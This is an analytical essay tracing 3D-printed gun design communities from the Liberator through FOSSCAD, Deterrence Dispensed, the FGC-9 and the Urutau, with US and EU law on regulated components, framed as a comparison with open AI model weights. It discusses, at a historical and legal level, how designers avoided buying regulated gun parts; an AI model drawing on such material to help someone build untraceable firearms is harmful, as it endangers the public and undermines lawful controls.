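# Decentralized 3D-printed gun design communities after the Liberator, and the comparison with open model weights

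## From the Liberator to many independent publishers

Decentralized 3D-printed gun design communities are loose networks of hobbyists, most of them anonymous or pseudonymous, who design guns that a household 3D printer can at least partly make. They test one another's designs and publish the files. These communities grew after May 2013, when the US government made the Texas group Defense Distributed remove the files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol, from its website. Copies stayed in circulation, and other people took up the design work. Since then, states, companies and private litigants have tried to stop people from publishing, sharing or improving such files.

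This history bears on a newer dispute about artificial intelligence. A developer that releases open weights publishes the learned numbers of an AI model, so anyone can download, run and change the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. How well the gun case applies to open weights depends on details that short accounts tend to omit, beginning with who the gun designers were and why they organized.

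### Files, frames and three kinds of gun

A printable gun file is a digital design from which a 3D printer can make a gun part. Most of the files that brought Defense Distributed into conflict with the government were computer-aided design (CAD) files, which engineers use to describe three-dimensional objects. The digital-rights group EFF explains that a second program uses the shape to calculate the path the printer's nozzle must follow. The CAD file therefore only describes a shape, and making a gun from it takes further work. Someone who dislikes a part can redraw it and publish the result, which hobbyists call a remix.

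CAD files for guns are older than the Liberator. *Desktop Firearms* (Hays, Ivan T. and Jenzen-Jones, 2020), a study for the consultancy Armament Research Services (ARES), traces them to the early 2000s, when they had little use outside commercial engineering. Cheap 3D printers later gave hobbyists a reason to want them.

As Walther (2014) points out in *Printing Insecurity*, US law regulates only the frame or receiver of a disassembled gun as a firearm. This is the body that holds the gun's working parts, called a frame in handguns and a receiver in other guns. An American who prints one can therefore buy the remaining parts with little scrutiny. Many other countries, including Germany, also control the parts that contain the force of the shot, such as the barrel and the bolt, so a printed frame makes much less difference there.

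Hays and colleagues sort printed guns into three classes by how much they rely on printed parts and whether they contain components that the law typically regulates.

A *fully printed gun*, such as the Liberator, is made almost entirely of printed plastic. The plastic has to withstand the pressure of the shot, and most of these guns deform or become unsafe after only a few shots.

A *hybrid gun* is mostly printed but uses ordinary hardware that no gun law controls for the parts where plastic would fail under stress. Hays and colleagues thought this the most viable class in countries with strict gun laws. Their leading example was the FGC-9, a carbine published in 2020 by Deterrence Dispensed, a later design group.

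A *parts-kit gun* has a printed frame and factory-made parts for most or all of the rest. It is generally the most reliable of the three types and often as capable as a gun from a shop. It also depends most on a legal market in gun parts, so it is largely an American option.

Hays and colleagues concede that some designs could fit either of two classes, and a fully printed gun with some metal reinforcement becomes a hybrid. They also rate durability and capability on the assumption that the builder follows the designer's instructions. The classification is still useful because "printed" guns, which news coverage has often treated as if they were all Liberators, have very different legal and practical requirements.

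### The Liberator and its removal

In 2012, Defense Distributed set out to publish a working gun design online. The group, led by University of Texas law student Cody Wilson, had raised $20,000 for what it called the "Wiki Weapon", according to Dezeen's *US government blocks downloads of 3D-printed gun*. Companies objected before any government did. The manufacturer Stratasys cancelled the lease on the group's printer. Then, as Washington debated new gun controls in the winter of 2012–13, websites took down gun files and forums removed gun enthusiasts.

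Wilson and his friends responded with DEFCAD, a file-sharing site of their own. A video announcing its launch in March 2013 promised "no takedowns, ever". "We wanted to be the wiki for guns," Wilson later told the Valley News, a New England newspaper. The newspaper describes the site's users as the first 3D-printing gun community. So before the State Department acted, a community of some kind had already gathered on a hub, a single site through which many designs passed.

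The group had already published a printable receiver for a semi-automatic rifle when it released the Liberator, a single-shot pistol, on 5 May 2013 (Walther gives 3 May). Police laboratories soon tested it. Walther reports that experts at the Austrian Interior Ministry judged it a deadly weapon but had to change the barrel after every shot. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives printed several versions. One fired with enough force to pierce a skull, and another exploded. The Liberator was a poor weapon and more dangerous to its user than a factory gun, but it showed that a stranger with a printer could now make something that fired.

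Nearly every account of the Liberator says that people downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. Dezeen's report attributes that figure to Defense Distributed, which had an obvious interest in a large number. The figure counts only downloads, and it is unknown how many people went on to print or fire the pistol.

On 8 May the State Department office that enforces arms export controls wrote to Wilson, asking Defense Distributed to take down the Liberator and a number of other files while the office determined whether publishing them broke export law. The theory was that foreigners can reach a public web page, so posting a weapon design there may amount to exporting it. *Ghost Guns*, a history of the dispute told through government documents, describes export control as the first tool the department turned to. The demand did not apply to making the gun. Walther stresses that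 although Defense Distributed lacked an export licence, an American could lawfully make such a gun at home for private use.

Wilson complied at once, despite the promise of "no takedowns, ever". A New Zealand file-sharing service also deleted its copies of the files. Other copies remained online, and Walther, writing the next year, thought it practically impossible to remove them from the internet. The libertarian magazine Reason (2013) reported on 14 May that readers were sending in photographs of their own Liberators and that the gun was "already reproducing–and evolving". Its reporter guessed, within days of the takedown, that it had made some fans keener to print one. The photographs show that people had begun copying and altering the gun before any successor group had a name.

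Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015, arguing that the restriction violated its right to free speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the files go back online. Several states then sued to stop publication, and a federal judge blocked it, first with a temporary restraining order and then with a preliminary injunction.

### FOSSCAD

The first sizable successor was FOSSCAD, short for Free Open Source Software Computer Aided Design. According to Hays and colleagues, followers of Defense Distributed put the removed files on other hosting services after the takedown, and some of them then formed FOSSCAD. The updated edition by Hays, Ivan T. and Jenzen-Jones (2023) repeats this account unchanged. If this account is right, the government's demand led fairly directly to the group's formation.

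FOSSCAD existed by 2013, so other accounts that date it to 2019 cannot be correct. Walther records that a user called Proteus posted files for a semi-automatic gun there on 23 September 2013, less than five months after the State Department's letter. The British news site MailOnline interviewed members in May 2014, and in 2015 Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Named After An Arrested Gunmaker* referred to FOSSCAD as an established community site. The 2019 date may come from confusion with Deterrence Dispensed, which took its name that year.

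FOSSCAD may be older than the takedown, but this is harder to settle. In MailOnline's *The terrifying reality of 3D-printed guns* (2014), a member who used the name Duce said the group had been working on printed gun components for about two years, which would mean it began in the spring of 2012, a year before the Liberator. This is one pseudonymous recollection in a tabloid, and Duce may have been referring to the hobby in general. The date is still plausible, because a blogger had printed a working rifle receiver in 2012 and DEFCAD had users before May 2013.

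The two accounts are compatible if the members were active before the group had its name. Some future members were probably designing gun parts before the Liberator appeared, and the takedown then gave them a reason to gather somewhere that Wilson did not run. Only the latest possible date, September 2013, is firm.

The motive is less certain than the date. Hays and colleagues attribute the spread of gun printing after 2013 largely to the publicity around Defense Distributed. Both the release and the government's response a few days later made headlines, so FOSSCAD's history doesn't show how many of its members would have joined if the State Department had not responded.

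FOSSCAD's members improved on Defense Distributed's receivers and added designs of their own. One member, under the pseudonym Derwood, released a hybrid gun in 2016 that the FGC-9 later descended from. Another, WarFairy, published a revolver in 2015 based on the work of Yoshitomo Imura and named it after him. Japanese police had arrested Imura the year before for making printed guns, but his plans stayed in circulation, as the Liberator's had after the letter to Wilson.

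A published file was not necessarily a working gun. WarFairy had not fired the revolver when Popular Science wrote about it, and Walther could find no video of anyone trying to shoot the Proteus design. The members who spoke to MailOnline were more measured than its headline. One of them, Shadowfall, said, "Someone could cause more harm with a hammer than with a Liberator." Duce thought a complete novice would need "probably a few months" to print a gun well.

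### Deterrence Dispensed

The group that published the FGC-9 began with a complaint about the quality of existing designs. *Behind the Mask* (Basra, 2023), a King's College London study of the designer known as JStark1809, gives the fullest account. JStark1809 lived in Germany and wanted a gun without asking the state for a licence. In 2018 he downloaded rifle designs from DEFCAD, taught himself enough CAD to open them, and found them incomplete and full of faults. He bluntly told Wilson so on Twitter, and Wilson told him to fix them.

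Most of this comes from podcast interviews that JStark1809 gave in 2019 and 2020, when he was already promoting his cause and had a persona to maintain. Basra was able to check one part of it. On 8 September 2018, Wilson publicly replied "fix it" to an account that Basra links to the designer. The complaint itself is gone because Twitter suspended that account, but the reply closely matches the story.

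The two men then exchanged private messages, and JStark1809 planned to meet Wilson and perhaps work with him. Later that month prosecutors charged Wilson with sexual assault of a 16-year-old girl, and police in Taiwan arrested him. (He later pleaded guilty to injuring a child, and a court sentenced him to probation in 2019.) His arrest left supporters of printed guns without their best-known figure. Their main site, DEFCAD, had also been down for long periods since the court order against publication that summer.

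JStark1809 found his first collaborators on the same site. "I left a few messages under a lot of those firearms on DEFCAD," he recalled, and a few people answered. He wrote to others directly on Twitter, including a gun enthusiast who called himself Ivan the Troll and became the group's spokesman. They tried several names, such as Boomstick Consolidated, before settling on Deterrence Dispensed, a play on Defense Distributed. JStark1809 described the group as "picking up where Defense Distributed" had left off.

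Hays and colleagues date the group to February 2019 and give a different explanation for its origin, saying that people from several online forums joined forces because Defense Distributed was still tied up in lawsuits. Co-author Ivan T. was a developer for Deterrence Dispensed, so their report draws on inside knowledge but is also partly the group's own history. The dates are compatible because recruitment began around September 2018 and the group adopted its name the following February.

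Several causes led to the group's founding, and not all of them were suppression. The court order plainly was, but Wilson's arrest was not, since the charge had nothing to do with gun files, though it removed the leader of the central organization at a critical moment. The complaint that started everything was about bad designs, which no government had caused. JStark1809 thought that without the arrest "maybe I would have actually joined Defense Distributed". He might have been guessing about himself, or flattering Wilson. If he meant it, the lawsuits did not make a separate group inevitable, and he might have done similar work inside Defense Distributed. The founding story also doesn't show whether the 2018 outages slowed or sped up design work.

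The new group grew quickly, but its size is uncertain. In May 2019 Slashdot's *3D-Printed Guns Are Back, and This Time They Are Unstoppable*, quoting Wired UK, reported Ivan the Troll's claim that thousands of people were taking part in the network and that he knew of at least 100 active developers. Basra puts the membership of Deterrence Dispensed's online community at almost 1,000 in August of that year, and warns that not every member designed, made or used printed guns. The larger figure may include people outside the group's own chat rooms, and Ivan, as a spokesman, had an interest in publicizing a high number.

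### The groups in order of time

FOSSCAD continued alongside Deterrence Dispensed. The Trace (2021), a news site that covers gun violence, named both among the informal collectives then doing most of the work to advance gun printing, while Wilson's organization remained the best known. Are We Cool Yet?, another pseudonymous design group, was active by the early 2020s, though its founding date is unclear.

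The Gatalog, which was publishing by 2021, is closer to a renamed part of Deterrence Dispensed than to a new group. A 2024 article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists the same pseudonymous figures under both names and describes tension between them and Wilson, who still ran DEFCAD. Counting names overstates the number of separate groups because people and designs moved between them.

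| Date | Group | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Defense Distributed | Begins the "Wiki Weapon" project |
| By March 2013 | DEFCAD | Opens as Defense Distributed's hub for gun files |
| May 2013 | Defense Distributed | Releases the Liberator, then removes it at the State Department's demand |
| By September 2013 | FOSSCAD | Hosts new designs by its own users; some members may have worked together since 2012 |
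| September 2018 | Deterrence Dispensed | JStark1809 begins to look for collaborators around this time |
| February 2019 | Deterrence Dispensed | Adopts its name |
| March 2020 | Deterrence Dispensed | Publishes the FGC-9 |
| By 2021 | The Gatalog | Publishes designs, with leading figures from Deterrence Dispensed |
| By the early 2020s | Are We Cool Yet? | Active as a design group; founding date unclear |

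## What it means for a gun to need no regulated parts

Gun laws rarely control every piece of a gun. Most of the pieces are springs, pins, screws and shaped metal with many other uses, so legislators choose a few components and require licences, serial numbers and buyer checks for those. A regulated part is any component that a given country's law has chosen in this way.

### Which component counts as the gun

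In the United States, the choice of which gun parts to regulate dates from the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Act defines a firearm as a weapon that uses an explosive to expel a projectile, or that someone could readily convert to do so (govinfo). The definition also covers silencers and the frame or receiver of such a weapon, but does not mention barrels or bolts. In *Beyond the FGC-9*, Veilleux-Lepage (2025) attributes the popularity of parts-kit guns in the United States to that omission, which leaves the other components on open sale.

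Some kits also include a partly finished frame for the buyer to complete at home, and these do not "sell freely", because a 2022 federal rule brought them under the act. According to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), companies that make these kits, or unfinished frames and receivers, must hold a licence, put serial numbers on their products and check buyers' backgrounds. The Supreme Court upheld the rule seven to two in March 2025, but decided only that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had the authority to adopt it.

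On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the rule violates the Second Amendment and is too vague to satisfy due process. His order protects only Defense Distributed, which now makes some of the products in question, and the members of the gun-rights group that sued alongside it, and it covers only some of the company's products. The rule still applies to everyone else. President Trump had ordered a review of it in February 2025, but AmmoLand's *ATF to keep Biden era frames and receivers rule in place* (2026) reported that the agency appeared to have decided against revising it.

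This litigation changes little for a person who prints a frame at home, because the 2022 rule binds companies that make and sell products, and that person doesn't buy the frame from anyone.

European law regulates a longer list of parts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sets minimum rules that every member state must enforce and may make stricter. It names the barrel, frame, receiver, slide, cylinder, bolt and breech block as "essential components" and puts each in the same legal category as the gun it belongs to, so someone who needs a licence for a pistol also needs one for its barrel. Manufacturers must mark these components, and states must register them. The German controls on barrels and bolts therefore reflect an EU-wide minimum. A newer EU regulation on imports and exports also names semi-finished firearms and semi-finished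 essential components.

| Component | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Frame or receiver | Counts as a firearm | Essential component |
| Barrel | Does not count as a firearm | Essential component |
| Bolt, breech block, slide or cylinder | Does not count as a firearm | Essential component |
| Silencer | Counts as a firearm | Not on the list of essential components |
| Partly finished frame | The 2022 rule applies, except to those the Texas order protects | Import and export rules name it |

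A European with a printed frame therefore still needs a barrel and a bolt, as the designer of the FGC-9 found. According to Basra, he asked on an internet forum in March 2018 where in the EU he could buy the barrel and bolt for a rifle. He considered smuggling them but gave up the idea for fear of a long prison sentence, and he thought the illicit market "basically impossible" for anyone without deep criminal connections. The posts were anonymous, and Basra carefully infers that he wrote them from his writing habits and the images he reused. If Basra is right, European controls kept this man from buying or smuggling the parts, and his remaining option was to design a gun for which he would not have to buy them.

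### The FGC-9

Controls on gun parts mostly apply when a part changes hands. A dealer checks the buyer's identity and licence, records the sale, and hands over a part whose serial number links it to that record. If some parts are printed and the rest are goods that shops sell for other purposes, no such sale takes place. The law on barrels is still in force, but no dealer is involved to apply it.

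JStark1809 announced his plans for the FGC-9, a gun that needs no regulated parts, in March 2019, and Deterrence Dispensed released the files a year later. A revised version, the Mk II, followed in April 2021. FGC stands for "Fuck Gun Control", and the 9 refers to the calibre. By then he wanted more than a gun for himself, and his declared goal was "to enable everyone around the world to manufacture firearms and ammo", whether or not their governments approved.

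Basra credits the FGC-9 with three advances over earlier printed guns. It required no components that were regulated in Europe. Its instructions were detailed enough for a novice to follow, unlike those of earlier releases. Builders could also rifle the barrel without buying a factory-made one. Rifling is the set of grooves inside a barrel that spin the bullet, greatly improving its accuracy and range.

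Only the first of these concerns the law. Basra writes that none of the gun's components "were – or are – regulated in Europe", which is true of the goods as a shop sells them. But the finished gun has a barrel and a bolt, which are essential components under the directive regardless of who made them. A gun that needs no regulated parts is more exactly one whose builder does not have to *acquire* any regulated part from someone else. Most of the confusion about the phrase comes from overlooking that the builder makes those parts.

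The idea was not new either. JStark1809 called the FGC-9 a "modern version" of the submachine gun whose plans the Englishman Philip Luty published in 1998, well before household 3D printers. Luty had shown that a determined person could make a working gun without a gun dealer, but his gun was metal and its maker had to be a competent metalworker. With the FGC-9, a 3D printer did much of that work, and a design group could answer a beginner's questions and publish a better version the next year. As a result, more people could realistically attempt such a gun.

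Hays and colleagues judged the FGC-9 broadly comparable to a commercial 9mm pistol or carbine in firepower and "potentially" in durability. Ivan T. did work for the group, so this opinion is not disinterested, but the gun's later use gives it some support. By 2023 Basra had listed sightings and seizures on five continents, among hobbyists, criminals, extremists and Myanmar insurgents.

### What the phrase does not mean

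Controlling components is only one part of gun control. JStark1809 treated it as the whole when he told a hackers' conference in October 2020, "We fucked gun control for good," and "Gun control is dead, and we killed it." Many people who repeat that the FGC-9 needs no regulated parts make a similar mistake. They think it means that the gun is legal to make, that nobody can trace it, or that a builder needs nothing the state controls.

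An FGC-9 made at home without authorisation is illegal throughout the European Union, including in the country where its designer lived. The EU directive defines illicit manufacturing to include making or assembling a firearm, or any essential component, without an authorisation, regardless of where the materials came from. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (February 2026) explicitly describes private manufacture with a 3D printer and without a dealer's authorisation as a form of illicit manufacturing.

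Penalties vary more than the prohibition does. The Commission points out that existing EU law settles what is illegal but lets each state decide what is criminal, and a study it ordered found large differences between states. The lack of regulated parts did not make the gun lawful in either of two FGC-9 cases. In Germany, a man who had assembled one, reportedly out of frustration with the Covid lockdowns, received a suspended sentence, as Basra reports in The Conversation. Britain is outside the EU but also forbids unlicensed manufacture, and a court there sentenced a man to five years for making two printed guns, one of them an FGC-9, according to Veilleux-Lepage. He pleaded guilty but maintains that he acted out of curiosity and never meant to produce a viable weapon.

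The claim is often true in the United States, where federal law generally allows people to make guns for personal use, though selling guns typically requires a licence. But that permission doesn't depend on the gun's parts, and it covers a home-built rifle full of factory components as well as an FGC-9. States can also withdraw or limit it. Illinois has banned homemade guns, and New Jersey requires their owners to register them and give them serial numbers. Federal law also regulates some guns by their assembled form, and the National Firearms Act of 1934 imposes extra requirements on rifles with short barrels. The act's reach became less certain in August 2026, when the Justice Department let a Texas ruling that limits its enforcement take effect. Deese (2026) reports in *DOJ letting Texas gun ruling take effect leaves 2A activists hopeful* that gun owners and dealers were left unsure where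 they stood. An American builder could therefore avoid every regulated part and still break the law because of the state they live in or the shape of the finished gun.

Whether a gun can be traced has little to do with whether it contains regulated parts. The European Commission describes guns made from downloaded designs as "unknown and untraceable from the outset". This is right in the technical sense, because the 2021 directive defines tracing as following a gun from its manufacturer to its purchaser, and a homemade gun without a serial number has no such trail. But an American parts-kit gun with a printed frame may be just as hard to trace, although most of it came from a factory and an EU state would control several of its components. An FGC-9 that its owner had registered and numbered under New Jersey's rules would be traceable, even if none of its parts came from a gun dealer.

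Police can also find the maker without being able to trace the gun. Officers reportedly identified JStark1809 himself after one of his online purchases raised suspicion. In May 2022 police in Bradford, in the north of England, stopped a car and found a man transporting an FGC-9, and they found many more components at an accomplice's house. The three men involved received sentences totalling 37 years for trying to supply other criminals. These are cases where the police succeeded, and nobody can count the builders they never noticed. Still, they show that people who handle an "untraceable" gun can be caught, because the word refers only to the gun's missing paperwork.

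Ammunition is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a builder needs nothing the state controls. The FGC-9 fires ordinary 9mm cartridges. Under the European Union directive, only an authorised dealer may trade in ammunition, each package of complete rounds must carry a batch number, and dealers should be able to refuse a sale that looks suspicious, for instance because the buyer seems not to know how ammunition works. A European who has built the gun without any checks therefore still has to pass one to buy ammunition for it.

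This control also has gaps. The directive counts the components of a cartridge as ammunition only where a member state has chosen to require authorisation for them, so the rules vary by country. The designers saw ammunition as a problem. JStark1809's stated goal included ammunition from the start, and his group later released a guide to making it, as Basra notes in The Conversation. The group would have had no reason to release the guide if it believed its gun was already free of state control. Basra doesn't say how many people have followed the guide, so it is better evidence that the designers were worried about ammunition than that they solved the problem.

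Components can also be unregulated in one country and controlled in another. A barrel is an ordinary purchase under US federal law but an essential component in the EU. US federal law controls silencers as firearms, but they are not on the EU's list. JStark1809 worked from the EU list, so the claim that his gun needs no regulated parts may not hold elsewhere. The Urutau, a hybrid gun by a Brazilian designer, was released in August 2024. According to its documentation, as reported by Veilleux-Lepage, national rules make some of the items it requires hard to buy.

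The lists also change. The United States added partly finished frames in 2022, and the EU has begun to regulate semi-finished components at its borders. In principle, a state could keep adding items until the FGC-9 required a regulated part. But each new item would be an ordinary product, and requiring a licence for it would burden many innocent buyers to hinder a few gun builders. Several governments have instead made it a crime to possess or share the files, and the Commission's 2026 proposal would extend these offences across the EU. Where such laws apply, the design itself becomes something a builder needs and the state controls.

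### Three aims and a quarrel about kits

The designers claim less for their work than JStark1809's slogan did. The Urutau came with a nine-page manifesto, "The New Second Amendment", which Veilleux-Lepage summarizes. The manifesto calls for a gun that is practical to make in cost, space, materials and knowledge, that governments would find difficult or impossible to regulate or prohibit, and that competes with factory guns in performance and reliability. It acknowledges that no existing design meets all three conditions, and names the FGC-9, the Urutau and one other hybrid gun as the nearest attempts.

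In their account, a gun can meet any two of the three aims at the expense of the third. A skilled machinist with a full workshop can make an excellent gun without buying anything from a dealer, but few people have the workshop or the skill. The crude weapon that killed former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 was easy to make and hard to prevent, but nobody would choose it over a factory gun. Parts-kit guns are practical and perform well, but they depend on factory parts, and a legislature could cut off the supply.

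Basra's three advances correspond fairly closely to these aims: the instructions made the FGC-9 more practical, the rifling brought it closer to a factory gun, and the absence of regulated purchases made it harder to prevent. Progress on each was partial. JStark1809 estimated that a novice would need eight days to make one from scratch, which is much more work than buying a gun from a shop where that is possible. The manifesto's word "invulnerable" is also too strong, because the designers have protected only the supply of parts from the state. Builders can still be prosecuted, as the sentences in Britain and Germany show, and those in Europe still have to obtain ammunition.

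In its sharpest passage, the manifesto calls parts kits a "distraction" to which Americans are "especially vulnerable", because they can still buy components that are impractical to make at home. The Urutau's designer, who uses the initials ZC, made a similar complaint to Ivan the Troll on X, arguing that reliance on kits stifles innovation and holds back guns that people can make entirely themselves. Veilleux-Lepage notes that Americans produce most of the popular remixes, while fully homemade hybrids tend to come from designers elsewhere, such as JStark1809 in Germany and ZC in Brazil. The two groups live under different laws and so have worked on different problems. Americans have little reason to design around the lack of a reliable barrel when they can order one, while German and Brazilian designers have little use for a printed frame that fits a kit people near them can't buy.

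ZC's side has a reasonable argument about risk, since whether kits are legal depends on one country's statute, which that country could amend. The manifesto also predicts that American restrictions will keep growing, and cites a history in which they were not reversed. The 2022 rule fitted that prediction, though it mostly did not affect ordinary parts-kit guns because it dealt with unfinished frames and the kits that include them. O'Connor's ruling of August 2026 does not fit the prediction, although it helps only a few parties and the gun control group Everytown expected the Justice Department to appeal.

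## What counts as improvement, and how designs improved

ZC complained that parts kits stifle innovation, yet the designers he was criticizing published new files all the time. Veilleux-Lepage, who reports the complaint, also writes that the community's "hivemind" drives "continuous, rapid innovation and iteration". Both views can be right, because "iteration" can mean designing a new gun, remixing an existing one, writing better instructions, or testing a gun until its faults appear. Some of these activities help a novice more than others, and a community can do a lot of one while making little progress on the rest.

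### Four kinds of iteration

A new design can let novices make something they couldn't make before, as the FGC-9 did for Europeans who could not buy a barrel. But there are fewer new designs than published files, because many files are copies or variants of others. *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023) catalogued gun designs found on seven public websites between the start of 2021 and April 2023. It recorded 2,133 entries, more than 70 of them for the Liberator and its variants. Grouping copies and variants together left about 85 fully printed guns, 170 hybrids and more than 750 parts-kit designs, roughly half the number of entries.

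Many of the remaining entries are remixes. *A Lot of Moving Parts* (2024), a study of Thingiverse, compares remixing to "forking" in software, where a programmer copies a project and develops the copy separately. Thingiverse is the largest site for sharing ordinary printable objects, and it links remixes to their originals so that anyone can trace a design's ancestry.

A small change to a design can matter to a novice if it meets a practical need. *Rapid Convergence* (2021) examined protective medical gear that volunteers had designed for a US National Institutes of Health website. Of 520 entries, 131 were remixes or other versions of existing models. Most of these made only incremental changes, typically to suit a different manufacturing method. Such a remix adds little to the design, but it may let a hospital volunteer use the printer they already own.

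Better instructions help a novice even when the gun stays the same. Only about half of the entries in Schaufelbühl and colleagues' catalogue came with instructions, and almost three quarters of those instructions were plain text files of a few pages at most. Longer manuals mainly accompany designs published since 2019, and the one for the FGC-9 Mk II runs to 194 pages. Length is a crude measure of quality, but Basra also considered the instructions one of the FGC-9's main advances. Instructions can also improve after release. Veilleux-Lepage describes a small hybrid pistol, released soon after the Urutau, whose designer first supplied a short document full of spelling mistakes before a more sophisticated guide followed.

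Testing reveals faults that don't show in a drawing. In FOSSCAD's early years, designers sometimes published guns they had never fired, so a novice who built one was in effect its first tester. By 2023, the established groups were asking selected people to try out a design and suggest changes before its release. This spares novices some failed attempts and perhaps an injury. The testers need to be people who may lawfully make and fire a homemade gun, and most of them live in the United States.

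### From the Shuty AP-9 to the FGC-9 Mk II

The FGC-9's ancestry shows how these kinds of work combine. The gun descends directly from the Shuty, a semi-automatic design that FOSSCAD member Derwood made public in several versions from 2015 onwards. The version that drew press attention appeared in January 2016, and its successor, the Shuty AP-9, in April 2017. The name refers to Philip Luty's submachine gun, though Hays and colleagues suggest that Derwood took little more than the name from it.

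Derwood had shown that a mostly printed gun could fire repeatedly, unlike the Liberator. But his gun still needed factory-made gun parts, including a barrel, which a European could not buy without a licence.

JStark1809 based the FGC-9 on the AP-9 but replaced the controlled parts with ones the builder could make. The instructions gave measurements in metric units.

The method of rifling a barrel at home predates the FGC-9. FOSSCAD publicized it, Deterrence Dispensed took it up, and Hays and colleagues cite descriptions of it from 2017 and 2019. Their report has a close connection to the technique, since Ivan T.'s biographical note lists work on it. So at least one of the three advances that Basra credits to the FGC-9 came from elsewhere. Much of JStark1809's achievement was to combine other people's solutions in one gun and explain it well enough for a beginner.

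People disagree about how much credit Derwood deserves for the FGC-9. It builds on a gun he had refined over several versions, so JStark1809 did not have to work out from scratch how a mostly printed gun could fire repeatedly. But the whole purpose of the FGC-9 was to remove the factory parts, which supports giving JStark1809 more of the credit. The disagreement is partly about whether the FGC-9 was a new design or a very ambitious remix.

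Public credit for the gun has mostly gone to JStark1809, with some going to Ivan the Troll, whom The New York Times' *3D Printed Guns Go Viral* calls its co-designer. The files often don't show who designed a gun, because people copy them from site to site and information gets lost. Schaufelbühl and colleagues could not always tell a gun's designer from the person who had uploaded it.

The Mk II followed in April 2021, about a year after the first version. It was still recognizably the same gun, and much of the improvement was for the builder, who got the long manual and an option that avoided one of the more demanding workshop skills. Meanwhile, Derwood released another gun developed from the AP-9 in May 2020 and a further one in June 2021, so the FGC-9 was only one branch of the AP-9 line.

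### The Urutau

The Urutau is less closely based on the FGC-9 than the FGC-9 is on the Shuty. Veilleux-Lepage says that the FGC-9 inspired the Urutau but treats it as a separate gun. ZC had the idea in 2019 and began active work in early 2021, before the Mk II came out. The files appeared on 21 August 2024.

ZC lived in Brazil, where the law made it hard for him to try out a gun but did not stop him from drawing one and sending the design to people who could. Because he could not test his own designs, he relied entirely on volunteers, most of them in the United States, who built the gun, fired it and told him what went wrong. The project's slogan was "Designed in Brazil, tested in America, and made in your home." Earlier groups had also worked across borders, but this project divided the labour so that each person did what local law allowed.

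The arrangement was slow. Members of Are We Cool Yet? did the first round of testing, but the work stalled and ZC moved it to the chat server that Deterrence Dispensed and The Gatalog used. The groups later argued over the promotional videos, and Are We Cool Yet? publicly demanded that its logo be taken out. ZC acknowledged the early testers' work and removed the logo. The Gatalog's test manager then could not finish reviewing the documentation on time, which delayed the release by a day. The Gatalog published its own edition a few days later.

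Testing also led to the removal of automatic fire, which promotional videos of the Urutau had shown. The published version fires only one shot for each pull of the trigger. ZC gave three reasons. The automatic mechanism was unreliable, the testers could not test it to a standard The Gatalog would accept, and the manual's writer refused to describe it, citing concerns about US arms-export rules, the same area of law the State Department had used against the Liberator. Export law therefore had some effect on what a Brazilian designer published.

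The unfinished gun did not stay within the test group. In November 2021 Swedish police arrested a 25-year-old white nationalist who, according to his indictment, had tried to make several printed guns, including a test version of the Urutau. He posted often in the community's chat rooms. The official release came almost three years later, so a design's publication date does not show when outsiders first had access to it.

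Veilleux-Lepage calls the Urutau "reportedly much easier to build than the FGC-9". ZC told a questioner on X that he had never assembled an FGC-9 and was relying on people who had built both guns for the comparison. The makers' time estimates don't differ much. The Urutau's manual allows just under a week of full-time work for someone who already has everything needed, while JStark1809 estimated eight days for a novice starting an FGC-9 from scratch. These estimates assume different starting points, and both come from people promoting their own guns.

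The Urutau's greater independence from gun shops is a clearer improvement. The FGC-9 still used a few components made for guns, though Europe did not regulate them, and the Urutau replaced those with general-purpose goods. But Veilleux-Lepage is inconsistent about whether the Urutau requires regulated materials. He describes it as made entirely of unregulated components, then lists one material for it among the "significant regulated materials" a builder needs. As with the FGC-9, whether the materials are regulated depends partly on the country.

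### The designs compared

| Design | Reliability | Ease of making | Dependence on regulated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberator (2013) | Poor, and dangerous to the user | Simple to assemble, but the result depended heavily on the printer | None to buy |
| Shuty AP-9 (2017) | Able to fire repeatedly | Some difficult parts came ready-made, but a novice had less guidance | High in Europe because of the barrel; low in the United States |
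| FGC-9 (2020) | Close to a factory gun, according to a report co-written by a Deterrence Dispensed developer | Several days of work, with instructions for novices | None to buy in Europe |
| FGC-9 Mk II (2021) | Good in a Dutch police test | Somewhat easier, with a much fuller manual than most designs have | None to buy in Europe |
| Urutau (2024) | Good, according to its makers | Easier than the FGC-9, according to builders whom ZC cites | Little or none, though some items are hard to buy in some countries |

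The reliability column needs the most caution. Most studies rank the three classes in the same order as the report by Hays and colleagues, and several, including the Schaufelbühl catalogue, cite it. The ranking is plausible but has less independent confirmation than the number of citations suggests, given Ivan T.'s work for Deterrence Dispensed.

Police tests provide better evidence for the first and last designs in this line, the Liberator and the FGC-9 Mk II. Austrian and American tests showed early on that the Liberator was fragile. Dent, Veilleux-Lepage and Zuppello (2023), in *Risks and Challenges in Online Communities for 3D-Printed Firearms*, report that later Dutch police tests found the FGC-9 Mk II could fire 2,000 rounds without failing. They don't say how many guns the police tested or who had built them. If the police tested a carefully built copy, the result shows what the design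 can do, but a beginner's copy might perform much worse.

The more reliable designs are also harder for beginners. Schaufelbühl and colleagues write that these classes are more complex and expensive and demand more skill. The Liberator had few parts and avoided this difficulty, which later hybrids partly offset with long manuals and simpler methods.

### How rapid was the progress?

The evidence for rapid progress is often a large number of files. The best-known example is a printable frame for a common pistol. According to Veilleux-Lepage, it inspired "nearly 150 'remixes'" that mostly changed its appearance, not its function.

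The figure comes from Schaufelbühl and colleagues' catalogue, which lists 147 *entries* based on that frame. They also found many duplicates between sites, so the number of distinct remixes is probably lower. The finding that these remixes were mostly cosmetic follows partly from the definition. The catalogue uses "remix" only for a variation whose changes are essentially aesthetic, so a version that improved the frame through essential design changes would not be counted as one.

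Even so, it is probably true that designers generally released many files with few changes. For example, the catalogue lists three frames from one group for the same pistol, decorated with a spider theme, a Spartan theme and a chain theme. The two most prolific designers in the catalogue, with 332 and 232 entries, mainly made parts-kit remixes. Their work would add a lot to a count of files per year, but much of it gave a novice nothing new except a choice of decoration.

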